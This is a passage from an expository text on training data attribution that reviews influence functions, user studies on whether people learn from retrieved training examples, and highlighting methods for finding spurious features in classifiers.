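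To recognize a pattern like this, the reader also has to know how common it is in the training data. Suppose 12 of the developer's top 20 tweets contain an exclamation mark. If 60% of the toxic tweets in her training set contain one, she would expect 12 in 20 toxic tweets chosen at random, so the list gives her no evidence. If only 10% do, she would expect two, and 12 is a strong clue. She can't tell which is the case from the 20 tweets alone.

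Ruis and colleagues made this comparison for the sources of their documents. For the reasoning questions, pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, were more common among the top 50 documents than in the pretraining data, by a factor of 50 for the smaller model and 62 for the larger one. For the factual questions, Wikipedia pages were five to six times as common as in the pretraining data.

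They also looked at the documents at the bottom of the ranking, which made the models' answers less likely. Code was overrepresented at both ends for the reasoning questions. Someone who read only the top documents could reasonably conclude that code helped the models reason, and would miss that much of the most harmful text was also code. The developer should therefore compare her list with the tweets that most opposed the prediction, as well as with a random sample. If exclamation marks are equally common in the supporting and opposing tweets, they are a less likely explanation for the error.

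### Examples that look irrelevant or lack their context

Some retrieved examples seem unrelated to the query. They may be outliers with very large gradients, or very short texts, which normalising favors. Ruis and colleagues found that the top document for one of their reasoning questions was entirely unrelated to the prompt, and suspected that noise had affected the ranking.

Discarding every example that looks irrelevant is risky, though. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrieved examples for facts, most of the verbless fragments named one of the right people or places. Grosse and colleagues also showed that with larger models, a reader is less likely to recognize a connection from shared words. *Rewriting History* (2025) lists as a limitation that influence functions can give high scores to documents that don't express the information in question, but the removal experiment with TRAK suggests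 that such documents can matter.

A retrieved example can look irrelevant for at least three reasons. The score may be wrong, the example may have affected the prediction through some accidental feature, or it may have a meaningful connection that the reader hasn't noticed. She can rarely tell which from the text alone. If she keeps only the examples that make sense to her, she will tend to confirm what she already suspected.

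Documents can also be confusing because the reader sees only part of them. The arithmetic worksheet begins mid-sentence, with "shown in numbers 7, 9 and 10", and the text about flies stops before its last sentence is complete. A tweet may have been a reply to something that isn't in the dataset. "Shut up!" could be an insult or delighted surprise, and the developer would need to see the conversation to know whether the label is right.

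Recording each document's source makes it easier to recover missing context. Madsen and colleagues store the web address of each chunk in Steerling-8B's training data, so a user who retrieves a chunk can inspect its source. The source page can help the user understand the chunk, but if the model saw the chunk without the rest of the page during training, the rest of the page can't explain the chunk's influence.

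### Searching the top 500 documents for an answer

Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether their models answered questions by recalling documents that contained the answer. They first tested whether influence scores could identify data that affects a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed 2,000 of them and fine-tuned it again. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 38% when they removed the most influential examples and 57% when they removed random ones. This supports the method, but the test used fine-tuning data and the main study looked at pretraining.

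To avoid reading every document, the researchers combined several kinds of search:

1. They divided each document's score by the length of its gradient and ranked the documents again, to filter out some of the noise.
2. They wrote a list of keywords for each question and searched the top 100 documents. For the question about the tallest mountain, the keywords included "highest", "Mount Everest" and "8848". A single matching keyword counted as a hit, which produced many false positives, and the researchers checked the hits by hand.
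3. They asked Command R+, a more capable language model with about 100 billion parameters, whether each of the top 500 documents contained the answer. They checked its positive results by hand too. It found every answer that they had already identified, and some others.
4. They ran the same kind of search on a random part of the 5 million documents, to see whether answers existed that the influence rankings had placed lower.

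The answer turned up in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it turned up twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A developer could therefore spend 17 hours reading the top 500 documents for a factual question without finding one that states the answer.

These percentages don't measure how often influence functions fail. The 5 million documents were a sample of the pretraining data and may not have contained the answers to some questions. This is more likely for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers also chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and there is less reason to expect the documents that led a model to a wrong answer to contain the correct one.

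When the sample did contain an answer, it often ranked highly. For the larger model, the researchers identified 17 documents that answered a factual question, and 15 of them were in the top 0.02% of the ranking. For the smaller model, 35 out of 73 were. These figures probably overstate how highly the answers ranked, because the researchers searched the top documents much more thoroughly than the rest.

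They also asked Command R+ to choose from a fixed set of descriptions of how each of the top 500 documents related to its reasoning question. This was less successful. The model applied "reasoning traces" to almost every document, so the researchers dropped that description. For the arithmetic questions, the most common remaining description was "other types of maths", which doesn't explain much. An automatic reader can quickly find a specific answer, but only if the researcher knows what to look for.

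The study's main finding was that documents that influenced one question about the slope of a line tended to influence other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. The average correlation between the rankings for different slope questions was 0.32 for the smaller model. For a control question that mentioned a slope but required no calculation, the correlation with the slope questions was only 0.05. The top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a general procedure from such documents. The evidence was weaker for questions that required solving a linear equation, because superficial similarities could explain most of the correlation.

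### A user study with planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested directly whether people can find an artifact by reading influential examples. They trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, after planting words in the training reviews that gave away the label. The planted words were of three kinds:

- **Adjectives.** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
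- **First names.** They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common names, such as Jacob or Emma.
- **Pronouns.** They changed the reviews so that male pronouns appeared only in positive ones and female pronouns only in negative ones.

The planted words did not reliably indicate the label in the test reviews, so the classifier made mistakes. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing, all from the researchers' own universities, tried to work out why. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and a different kind of planted word. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the most likely artifacts and the label each one went with. They could also enter their own text and see how the classifier labeled it.

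| What the students saw | Accuracy in identifying the artifacts | Average number of model calls | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| The misclassified review, with important words highlighted | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews, with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students almost never identified the artifacts from influential reviews alone. Their accuracy was 3.7%, or about two words out of 54 across all nine students if accuracy means the share of planted words they named. Training-feature attribution, which highlights the words that made those reviews influential, raised accuracy to 47.0%.

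Students could call the model to test an idea, for instance by adding "cinematic" to a negative review to see whether the label changed. Those who saw only whole reviews made 6.4 calls over ten misclassified reviews, which suggests they got stuck because they had few ideas to test. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that these students mostly gave up early. This barely shows in the recorded times, since the students spent almost as long on this task as on the one with highlights in the misclassified review.

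Eight minutes is also very little time for the task. At 250 words a minute, the students could read 2,000 words, or 200 for each misclassified review and all of its influential examples, so they can't have read many of the retrieved reviews in full. The study therefore shows what people learn from whole examples in a few minutes, which is probably a realistic amount of time for debugging, but it doesn't show that the answer was impossible to find.

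The design has other limits. With only nine participants, one or two people could account for much of the gap between 31.6% and 47.0%, although the gap between 3.7% and the other results is harder to explain this way. The researchers paired explanations with artifacts at random, so one kind of explanation may have had more of the easier artifacts. They tested only one influence method, RelatIF, computed over only the last layer of BERT, and a different method might have retrieved more revealing reviews. No group used the classifier without seeing an explanation, so we don't know how many of the planted words the students could have found by trial and error.

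The choice of artifacts favored highlighting most of all. Every artifact was a single word, and the researchers told the students to look for words that correlated with a review's label. Highlighting "cinematic" almost reveals the artifact, whereas in plain text the word is unremarkable in a film review. Highlighting single words would help less if the artifact were a sentence structure.

The same paper has an example of such an artifact, which the researchers found by reading whole examples. For questions that their model got wrong in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential training examples often had the same structure as the query. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" The repeated structure is easy to notice because the subjects are unrelated.

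To check whether the model relied on this structure, they reworded the test questions. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of the model's predictions. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but did so only 23% of the time. Whole examples can therefore reveal an artifact when it is a visible pattern in a short question. However, the people who noticed this one were experts studying their own model, so their task was easier than the students'.

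### Later evidence

No one appears to have directly replicated the study with planted words. The closest experiment, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used images and a much larger group of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers were normal, while others relied on a visual signal that the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants that there might be such signals.

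Participants who saw the most influential training images gave both the normal and the flawed classifiers a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible signals. Unwarned participants who saw only the classifier's predictions gave both kinds a median of 4. The training images made unwarned participants more cautious about both kinds of classifier but didn't help them tell the two kinds apart. The only group that clearly rejected the flawed classifiers, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

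This experiment asked people to judge a classifier, not to find the cause of an error, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 3.7%. It does show that making examples quick to read doesn't solve the problem, since the participants only had to look at pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also examined the rankings without human participants. When the query contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for a flawed classifier than for a normal one. The rankings did contain evidence of the flaw, but to find it, a user would already have to suspect the signal and choose a query that contained it.

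## Who reads the examples, and whether they help

The nine students in the study with planted words knew machine learning, and their task was to find out what was wrong with a classifier. Most people who see a prediction have neither that knowledge nor that task. Suppose a website hides the tweet "yo! that's sick" because the classifier labels it toxic. The developer can add training tweets and retrain. A moderator can overrule the classifier but can't change it. The person who wrote the tweet can only complain, and seeing the training example "shut up!" would hardly help her.

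Whether an explanation helps also depends on what researchers measure. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies of explanations of all kinds and sorted the measures into understanding, trust, usability, and the performance of people and AI working together. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people how well they understand a model or by testing them, for instance by having them predict its next output. Explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better, but the effects on tested understanding and on trust were mixed. More trust isn't always an improvement, since a moderator who trusts a wrong prediction will leave the tweet hidden.

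### What developers and other users want

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with ten potential users of instance attribution about what they needed. The interviews took place in 2023. All ten people worked with machine learning outside research, in areas such as health care, recruitment and self-driving vehicles. Six developed models and four only used them. None of the ten had heard of instance attribution.

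The people who only used a system generally had little interest in its training data. They used its suggestions when helpful, and otherwise ignored them or reported a bug. One health worker wanted to know more about how the system worked but was too busy to look into it. These users worried more about how far to trust a system and whether they were using it correctly.

The developers spent most of their time on data and often traced errors to missing entries, wrong labels or outdated records. One developer thought instance attribution could save time by finding faulty data. Some wanted to see the faulty training examples, while others wanted examples similar to the case in question.

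The researchers then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Each participant imagined working on a bird-identification app and a credit-scoring app, and tried out a mock debugging tool that showed one wrong prediction and the training examples most relevant to it. Participants chose how many examples to see, from one to ten, and how the tool would measure relevance. They could choose the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight, and could have that effect measured on the loss or on a probability.

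Participants chose ten examples about 64% of the time and never chose one or two. They said a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their ideas about its cause. But ten was the maximum, so some might have wanted more. The preference may also have had little to do with reading the examples. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, and changing ten examples will usually have a larger effect than changing one.

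The result may not carry over to long text. The tool showed bird photos and rows of financial data, so looking at ten examples took little more effort than looking at one. Ten web pages would take much longer to read. Even with these short examples, participants wanted the group small enough to "keep the analysis manageable".

Participants disagreed on what the tool should measure. The effect of giving a training example extra weight got 39% of the choices, removing it 38% and changing its label 23%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The choice depended on what each person thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspected that the training set had too few pictures of a species would want to add data, and the effect of removing a picture doesn't directly show whether that would help. The usual leave-one-out effect therefore suits only some potential users.

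Both samples were small, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts. The survey also recorded people's preferences in a hypothetical situation, which doesn't show that the examples would have helped them fix a model.

### Similar images beside a prediction

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested what happens when people see similar training examples next to a prediction. They ran two experiments with 349 people recruited online. Participants saw handwritten digits, each with the label a neural network had given it, and rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the conditions also showed the three training images that the network represented as most similar to the digit. The others showed three unrelated digits, so that the screen looked much the same.

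The similar images made wrong labels seem slightly more correct. The average rating for a wrong label rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. The images made no reliable difference to the ratings of right labels. They also had no significant effect on trust in the system or satisfaction with it. Trust was significantly lower when the network got 30% or 60% of the labels wrong than when it got 3% wrong.

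It's unclear whether the higher ratings are a bad sign. In one example, the network had labeled a 6 as a 0, and the similar training images were zeros that looked like sixes. A person who sees them may understand how the mistake happened and judge it less harshly, while still knowing it's a mistake. Ratings below 2 suggest that most people did know. But the experiments didn't test understanding, for instance by asking participants which other sixes the network would get wrong, so they can't show whether the images taught people anything about the network.

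The similar images also affected the ratings much less than the error rate did. In the first experiment, people who saw 3% wrong labels rated those labels 1.23 on average, while people who saw 60% rated them 1.99. Seeing more mistakes apparently made each one look more acceptable.

### When the reader doesn't know the subject

To find out what happens when people don't already know the digits, Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers both familiar Arabic numerals and digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each label came with the three most similar training images. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name.

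With the Kannada digits, participants found it harder to tell right labels from wrong ones, and they took longer. A person who doesn't know the script can see that two shapes differ by a small loop, but not whether the loop makes one of them a different number. The similar images aren't enough to tell, because they could show the same digit written differently or a different digit that looks alike. Every participant saw similar images in both scripts, so the study shows that the task is harder without expertise, but not whether the images helped.

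*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a test with experts. Eleven physicians and three medical students looked at single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, which a neural network had sorted into normal beats and three kinds of irregular ones. They thought aloud as they decided how to classify each beat. The researchers gave them three different displays:

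- **Highlighted regions.** The predicted class and its probability, with the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most to the prediction marked.
- **Similar heartbeats.** The 50 nearest training examples, with a chart of how many belonged to each class.
- **Similar heartbeats with an editor.** The same display, plus tools to stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and see how the prediction changed.

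Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the network had classified wrongly. The table gives the average share of predictions that participants agreed with.

| | Highlighted regions | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats with an editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown highlighted regions, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. They often looked for something in the heartbeat that would justify the network's answer, and some dropped their own first assessment. When shown similar heartbeats, they accepted about half of the wrong predictions. The editor didn't lower this rate further, though participants used it to test their ideas. For example, a physician who thought the network had classified a beat as irregular because it was narrow could stretch it and see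 whether the prediction moved towards normal.

These results are more encouraging than those with digits, but they don't show that similar examples improved diagnoses. The researchers measured agreement with the network, and participants who didn't accept a wrong prediction often just wanted more information about the patient. No display showed the prediction alone, so the difference could mean that highlighting misled people, not that similar examples helped them. The chart of classes may also explain part of the difference, since a physician who sees 30 neighbours in one class and 20 in another has a reason to doubt the prediction before looking at any heartbeats. With 14 participants and four wrong predictions per display, the percentages are also imprecise.

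The participants' comments show more clearly what expertise adds. Ten of the 14 explained the network's behaviour in medical terms, using features they recognised in the neighbours, such as a broad spike typical of one kind of irregular beat. They also questioned the data. Some neighbours labelled irregular looked normal to them, and one participant asked why certain others were labelled normal. A label that looks wrong can still be correct, because the people who labelled the data had also seen the beats before and after each one, which neither the participants nor the network had.

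The person who can change the training data often lacks this kind of knowledge. A developer in telecommunications told Nguyen and colleagues that "I cannot know if the model is doing the correct thing" without asking the business side. The developer with the mislabelled tweet has the same problem if she doesn't know that "sick" is praise here. Someone who can tell her probably can't retrain the classifier, so the two may have to read the retrieved examples together.

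### Why a document is harder to compare than an image

The interface for heartbeats could draw several neighbours on top of one another, so that similar ones looked almost like a single line and an unusual one stood out immediately. With two photographs of birds, the eye takes in most of the features at once. There's no equivalent for documents, which a person has to read one after another, remembering what was in the first while reading the fifth.

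People's preferences fit this account. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked 455 people online to choose the better of two explanations for a prediction. When similar training examples were one of the options, people chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for electrocardiograms and 70.9% for short audio clips. For text, they preferred a method that highlights words in the input, choosing it in 70.4% of its comparisons.

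The researchers chose tweets because they are short, so reading time can't fully explain the result. In one illustration, the similar examples for a tweet that the model classified as positive included "shopping with my bestst!" and "glee club party." These take seconds to read, but they don't show which words made the model treat them as similar. Highlighting at least suggests which words mattered. Still, the study measured only which explanation people liked, and they may like one that misleads them.

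Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, measured how accurately people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive, a task on which people usually do no better than chance. The classifier was right 87% of the time. One group saw each review alongside the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data. Other groups saw highlighted words, the classifier's prediction, or a combination. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers.

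Showing people explanations without the classifier's prediction improved their accuracy only slightly. Showing the prediction improved it by about 21% in relative terms, and adding a statement that the classifier was highly accurate raised the improvement to about 46%. If people started at 50% accuracy, they would reach about 60% and 73%, still below what they would get by copying the classifier every time.

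When Lai and Tan showed people an explanation along with the prediction, the participants' accuracy rose about as much as when they were told the classifier was very accurate. The explanation may therefore have persuaded people to follow the prediction more than it helped them judge the review. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they weren't simply obeying. But an explanation that makes people defer to the classifier improves their decisions only when the classifier is better than they are.

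### Relying on a model that is wrong

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites two 2023 studies with contrasting results. In Chen and colleagues' study, when the AI was right, people predicted incomes more accurately with similar examples than without any AI assistance. Some of this gain could have come from the AI's prediction rather than the examples. In Cau and colleagues' study of stock-market decisions, people relied too much on the AI when it was confident but wrong, and more so with examples than with explanations based on features or rules.

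Physicians accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw similar examples, which is the opposite of the stock-market result. Expertise may be part of the reason, since a physician can notice when the examples don't really match the patient. A person without that knowledge may take several past cases with the same outcome as support for the prediction. The studies also differed in their tasks and displays, so this is only a guess.

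Recent research on explanations in general has not settled whether they help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews mixed evidence, including several studies in which explanations made people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and that studies should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. Its first experiment shows the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to determine which one changed a person's decision. This design would have made the study with physicians easier to interpret.

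Some recent work replaces the human reader with a language model. *LoRIF* (2026) evaluates an influence method of the same name by retrieving the top training example for each of 1,000 queries per model and having a language model judge how relevant it is. The paper takes the results to suggest that LoRIF's examples are easier for humans to inspect than those of LoGra, a competing method. It acknowledges that the judge may have preferences of its own. It also acknowledges testing only the first example on each list, whereas nobody in Nguyen and colleagues' survey wanted to see just one.

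*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the participants in user studies with AI models. One prompt tells the model to act as a participant with some technical knowledge and gives it a prediction about a census record, along with the two nearest training records. Researchers can run many studies quickly this way. But a language model can read ten long documents in seconds without losing patience, so its answers are poor evidence of how people cope with a long list of examples.

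No controlled study appears to have had people read the most influential training documents for a language model's output and then make a decision or repair the model. Most of the evidence that retrieved examples help people comes from images and other short inputs, and much of it concerns examples chosen by similarity rather than influence.

### Readers who can't see the training data

Many people cannot read the retrieved examples. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial language-model services don't disclose their training data. Some other models, such as OLMo, have training data that is open to anyone. An outsider who suspects that a closed model learned from a particular text can prompt it with the beginning and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the text was probably in the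 training data, but this doesn't show that the text affected any other answer. If it doesn't, the model may still have trained on the text without memorising it.

Privacy or licensing can stop a company from showing training examples even when it is willing to explain a prediction. The nearest examples for a loan application are other people's financial records, and those for a heartbeat are other patients' medical records. A bank's developer may have permission to read the financial records, but the applicant does not. A contract may let a company train on licensed articles but not show them to users. The company could run the attribution itself and release only a summary, but the reader would then have to trust both the method and the company's account of the results.

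Wührl and colleagues describe what different groups want from attribution in language models, often for reasons other than explaining an error. Creators may want payment, credit, or a way to object when a model misrepresents their work. Users want to avoid plagiarism and check whether a source is trustworthy. Publishers, platforms and AI companies act as intermediaries between these groups and want to protect their own revenue and reputations. These interests can conflict. For example, when someone uses a language model to check a fact, creators may want it to quote their work so that readers can see what they wrote, while the user may prefer a short answer.

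The best ranking also depends on the goal. Wührl and colleagues suggest that when several sources match an output, the oldest should usually get the credit, so that people can't claim a text by copying it. They would also leave out common knowledge that needs no source. A developer looking for the cause of an error would want neither rule. If the model learned a false claim mainly from a hundred recent copies of an old article, she needs to see the copies. She also needs to see widely repeated phrases, because one of them may have caused the error.

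For creators and users, similarity may be the more practical basis for attribution, because they can see the connection themselves. Influence is closer to what a creator might mean when she says a model used her work. But Wührl and colleagues point out that influential texts may seem unrelated to the output, and that we don't yet know whether non-experts can use them. Hundreds of texts may also support a single output, so someone has to decide which to show first.

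The company ProRata and an organisation that represents 99% of the Danish news industry agreed on a service that looks up news articles when it answers a question and attributes its answers to those articles rather than to training data. The publishers control which articles it can use. The attribution gives readers a source to check and publishers a basis for payment. It doesn't show what the underlying model learned in training, so it wouldn't help a developer find the training examples behind an error.

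## Reducing what a person has to read

The developer with the mislabelled tweet can see her training data, but she still has 50 tweets to read and doesn't know which words in them mattered. Software can mark those words, leave out repetitive tweets, or sort the tweets by theme. Each method saves time by hiding part of the evidence, so she also needs a way to compare the summary with the full tweets.

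### Highlighting the words that made an example influential

Training-feature attribution marks which parts of a retrieved example make it important to the query. The calculation is exact for linear regression. Suppose a model trained on two tweets predicts toxicity scores by counting rude phrases and exclamation marks. "Shut up!" has one of each and a score of 3, while "shut up" has only the rude phrase and a score of 1. The model fits both tweets by adding 1 for a rude phrase and 2 for an exclamation mark, so it gives "yo! that's sick", which has only an exclamation mark, a score of 2.

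*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows how to divide such a prediction among the training examples, and then among the features of each one. Without the penalty term that the paper includes, the formula is

$$f(q) = \sum_i y_i \sum_k x_{ik}\,(A\,x_q)_k$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of training example $i$, $y_i$ is that example's label, $x_q$ lists the query's features, and $A$ is the inverse Hessian of the total loss. For the two tweets, $A\,x_q$ is $(-1, 2)$. "Shut up!" contributes $3 \times (-1 + 2) = 3$ to the prediction. The exclamation mark accounts for +6 of this and the rude phrase for −3, so a highlight on this tweet would fall on the exclamation mark. "Shut up" contributes −1, for a total of 2. The rude phrase counts against the prediction because the more of the score of 3 it explains, the less is left for the exclamation mark to explain.

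Deep networks don't allow an exact split like this. The usual substitute is the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's input, $\nabla_x I(z, q)$, which measures how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Words can't change slightly, so for text the software takes gradients with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, then combines them into one value per word. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. This accounts for larger changes but requires more computation.

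Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe several ways to make these values usable. A heatmap shades the words in the training examples that most supported or opposed the prediction. This suits patterns that a person has to see in context, such as two sentences sharing many words. To find single words, they take the top and bottom 10% of training examples by influence, pick the highest-valued word in each example, and list the words that come up most often. Another method skips the gradients and trains a small classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words, then flags the words with the largest weights as suspect.

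### How often the highlights found a known fault

Some film reviews on IMDB contain a rating, such as "8/10", and a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative can learn to rely on the rating instead of the rest of the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and reversing it, so that a 9 became a 1, changed 34%.

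They then checked whether each method put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for a test review. Integrated gradients on the test review alone did so 78% of the time, and ordinary gradients 64%. The table shows the results for methods that combine a way to choose training reviews with a way to find the important words in them.

| Training reviews chosen by | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Small word classifier |
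|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 84% | 53% | 99% |
| Influence (RelatIF) | 98% | 78% | 48% |

Influence without highlighting scored 0%, but this figure doesn't measure what a reader would find. To get a list of words from influence alone, the researchers weighted every word in the influential reviews equally. Such a list probably fills up with words common in all reviews, whereas a person might notice "8/10" straight away.

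The best combinations did better than highlighting the test review, but two of the six did worse. The ranking changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on another task, using the model that assumes one sentence implies another if they share many words. Highlighting a test pair can't reveal this artifact, because every word of its second sentence also appears in the first. In the training pairs only some words are shared, so a highlight on a shared word is informative.

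With Euclidean distance and integrated gradients, the top highlighted word was shared for 81% of the queries, though this combination had found the fewest ratings of the four that used gradients. With influence and ordinary gradients, which had found 98% of the ratings, the top word was shared for 38% of the queries. A random word would have been shared 17% of the time. A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with her model can't tell which combination to trust, so she should try more than one.

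### From a wrong label to a tested suspect

The toxic-tweet example comes from a real investigation, and nobody had planted the fault. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets from a dataset whose labels were hate speech, offensive and non-toxic. They couldn't find the cause of the classifier's mistakes by reading the influential training tweets, so they turned to highlighting.

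The researchers collected the most important words across all the misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a list of hate-speech terms. Highlighting the misclassified tweets gave ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". Highlighting the influential training tweets gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To test each suspect word, they found tweets that contained it, replaced it with a blank token, and counted how often the predicted label changed.

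| Masked word | Changed predictions | Named by highlights in misclassified tweets | Named by highlights in training tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 33.3% | No | Yes |
| you | 13.6% | Yes | Yes |
| the | 12.7% | Yes | No |
| is | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| . | 12.1% | Yes | No |
| : | 11.1% | Yes | No |
| @ | 10.5% | Yes | Yes |
| ! | 7.6% | No | Yes |
| & | 7.1% | Yes | No |
| trash | 5.0% | No | Yes |
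| Random word | 1.8% | – | – |

Both lists are much better than chance. The advantage of looking at the training tweets comes almost entirely from the word "white". Without it, the other five words on that list changed 9.8% of predictions on average, compared with 11.2% for the six words from the misclassified tweets. "White" is also less clearly an artifact than punctuation is, because "white trash" is an insult and removing "white" from it can be a good reason to change the label.

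The masking test shows that the classifier relies on a token, but not that the highlighted training tweets caused this reliance. The developer would have to test that by deleting the exclamation marks from the retrieved tweets, retraining, and comparing the result with what happens when she deletes other characters from the same tweets instead. She could do this in an afternoon with a small classifier.

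The procedure also needs a set of test examples on which the fault causes errors. If rude tweets also have more exclamation marks than friendly ones in the test set, a classifier that counts exclamation marks will mostly be right, leaving few mistakes to investigate. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this the biggest caveat to their approach and suggest having people write difficult test examples while they investigate. The developer could start by writing twenty friendly tweets full of exclamation marks.

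Training-feature attribution also has the weaknesses of both methods it combines. The influence scores may be wrong for a deep network, and then the highlights explain the wrong examples. Some kinds of highlighting look much the same for a model with random parameters as for a trained one, so the developer should recompute the highlights with an untrained copy of her classifier and ignore the original ones if both sets fall on the same words.

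Even accurate highlights can mislead, because they show words separately. In "not bad at all", a highlight on "bad" hides that the phrase is praise. For the yes-or-no questions where the model relied on the form "Is X the same as Y?", the small word classifier gave "same" one of its ten largest weights in half the cases. This helped, but a person still had to read the questions to see that the structure mattered. The students in the study with planted words did best with highlighted training reviews, but they were looking only for single words.

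### Highlights in images and long documents

Highlighting an image produces a blurry region rather than the list of words that highlighting a text produces, because a pixel means little by itself. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* ranks training images by the cosine of their gradients with the query's gradient, then takes the gradient of that cosine with respect to each pixel. To reduce noise, it averages the result over 50 copies of the training image with small random changes.

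The highlighted part of a training image depends on the query. If the image contains a person and a dog, the person is highlighted when the query is another person, and the dog when the query is another dog. In one case, the model mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most influential training images showed a dalmatian and a dog with a sheep, and in the second the dog was highlighted. For the classifier that relied on a red patch, a standard method that highlights parts of the query highlighted the sheep, since the misclassified picture had no patch. Only highlights in the training images could reveal that the classifier relied on the patch.

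The researchers tested the highlights on small photographs. They kept the most important pixels of an influential image, replaced the rest with those of the average image, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. Keeping 10% of the pixels lowered the loss on the query by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. Training on the whole image lowered it by 0.218, so the highlighted pixels accounted for much, but not all, of the effect. Keeping 20% lowered the loss by only 0.078, which suggests that replacing part of an image itself affects the result. The advantage over random pixels disappeared when around 70% of the pixels were kept.

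Loss can also be used to highlight the relevant parts of a language model's training documents. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation by measuring how training on an output affects the model's loss on the training passages. They train one copy of the finished model for ten steps to make its own output more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. They compare the two copies' losses on each passage, assuming that a passage whose loss is affected by training on the output also influenced that output. Because a passage's loss is an average over its tokens, the difference can be calculated for each token, and a reader can look first at the tokens where it is largest.

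These highlights mark only the words the model learned to predict. If the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is influential, the highlight may fall on "France" alone, although the model needed "Paris" and "capital" to learn anything from it. A gradient with respect to the input would mark those words as well. Berdoz and colleagues tested their ranking of passages by removing the top ones and retraining. For four texts from a small model trained on literature, this raised the loss more than removing the passages that BM25, TrackStar or a text encoder ranked highest. The passages were only 256 tokens long.

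Scores for individual tokens can also improve the ranking of long documents. Most gradient methods use the average loss over a document, so a page with one relevant sentence scores poorly. Suppose ten tokens contribute 0.1 each and the others nothing. The average is 0.05 in a 20-token note but 0.001 in a 1,000-token page. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds up only the highest token scores, which would rank the note and the page equally, and reports that this improves attribution. A score based on the top tokens doesn't show whether another paragraph opposed the output, so the reader still has to look at the rest of the page.

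### Choosing examples that differ from one another

Highlighting makes each example quicker to read, but a list of ten near-copies still wastes most of the reader's time. The same examples can also come up for every query. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) examined a model that classifies film reviews and found that, among the training sentences it tested, the same two were the most influential for almost every query. These two probably helped the model with sentiment in general, so they are little help in explaining any one prediction.

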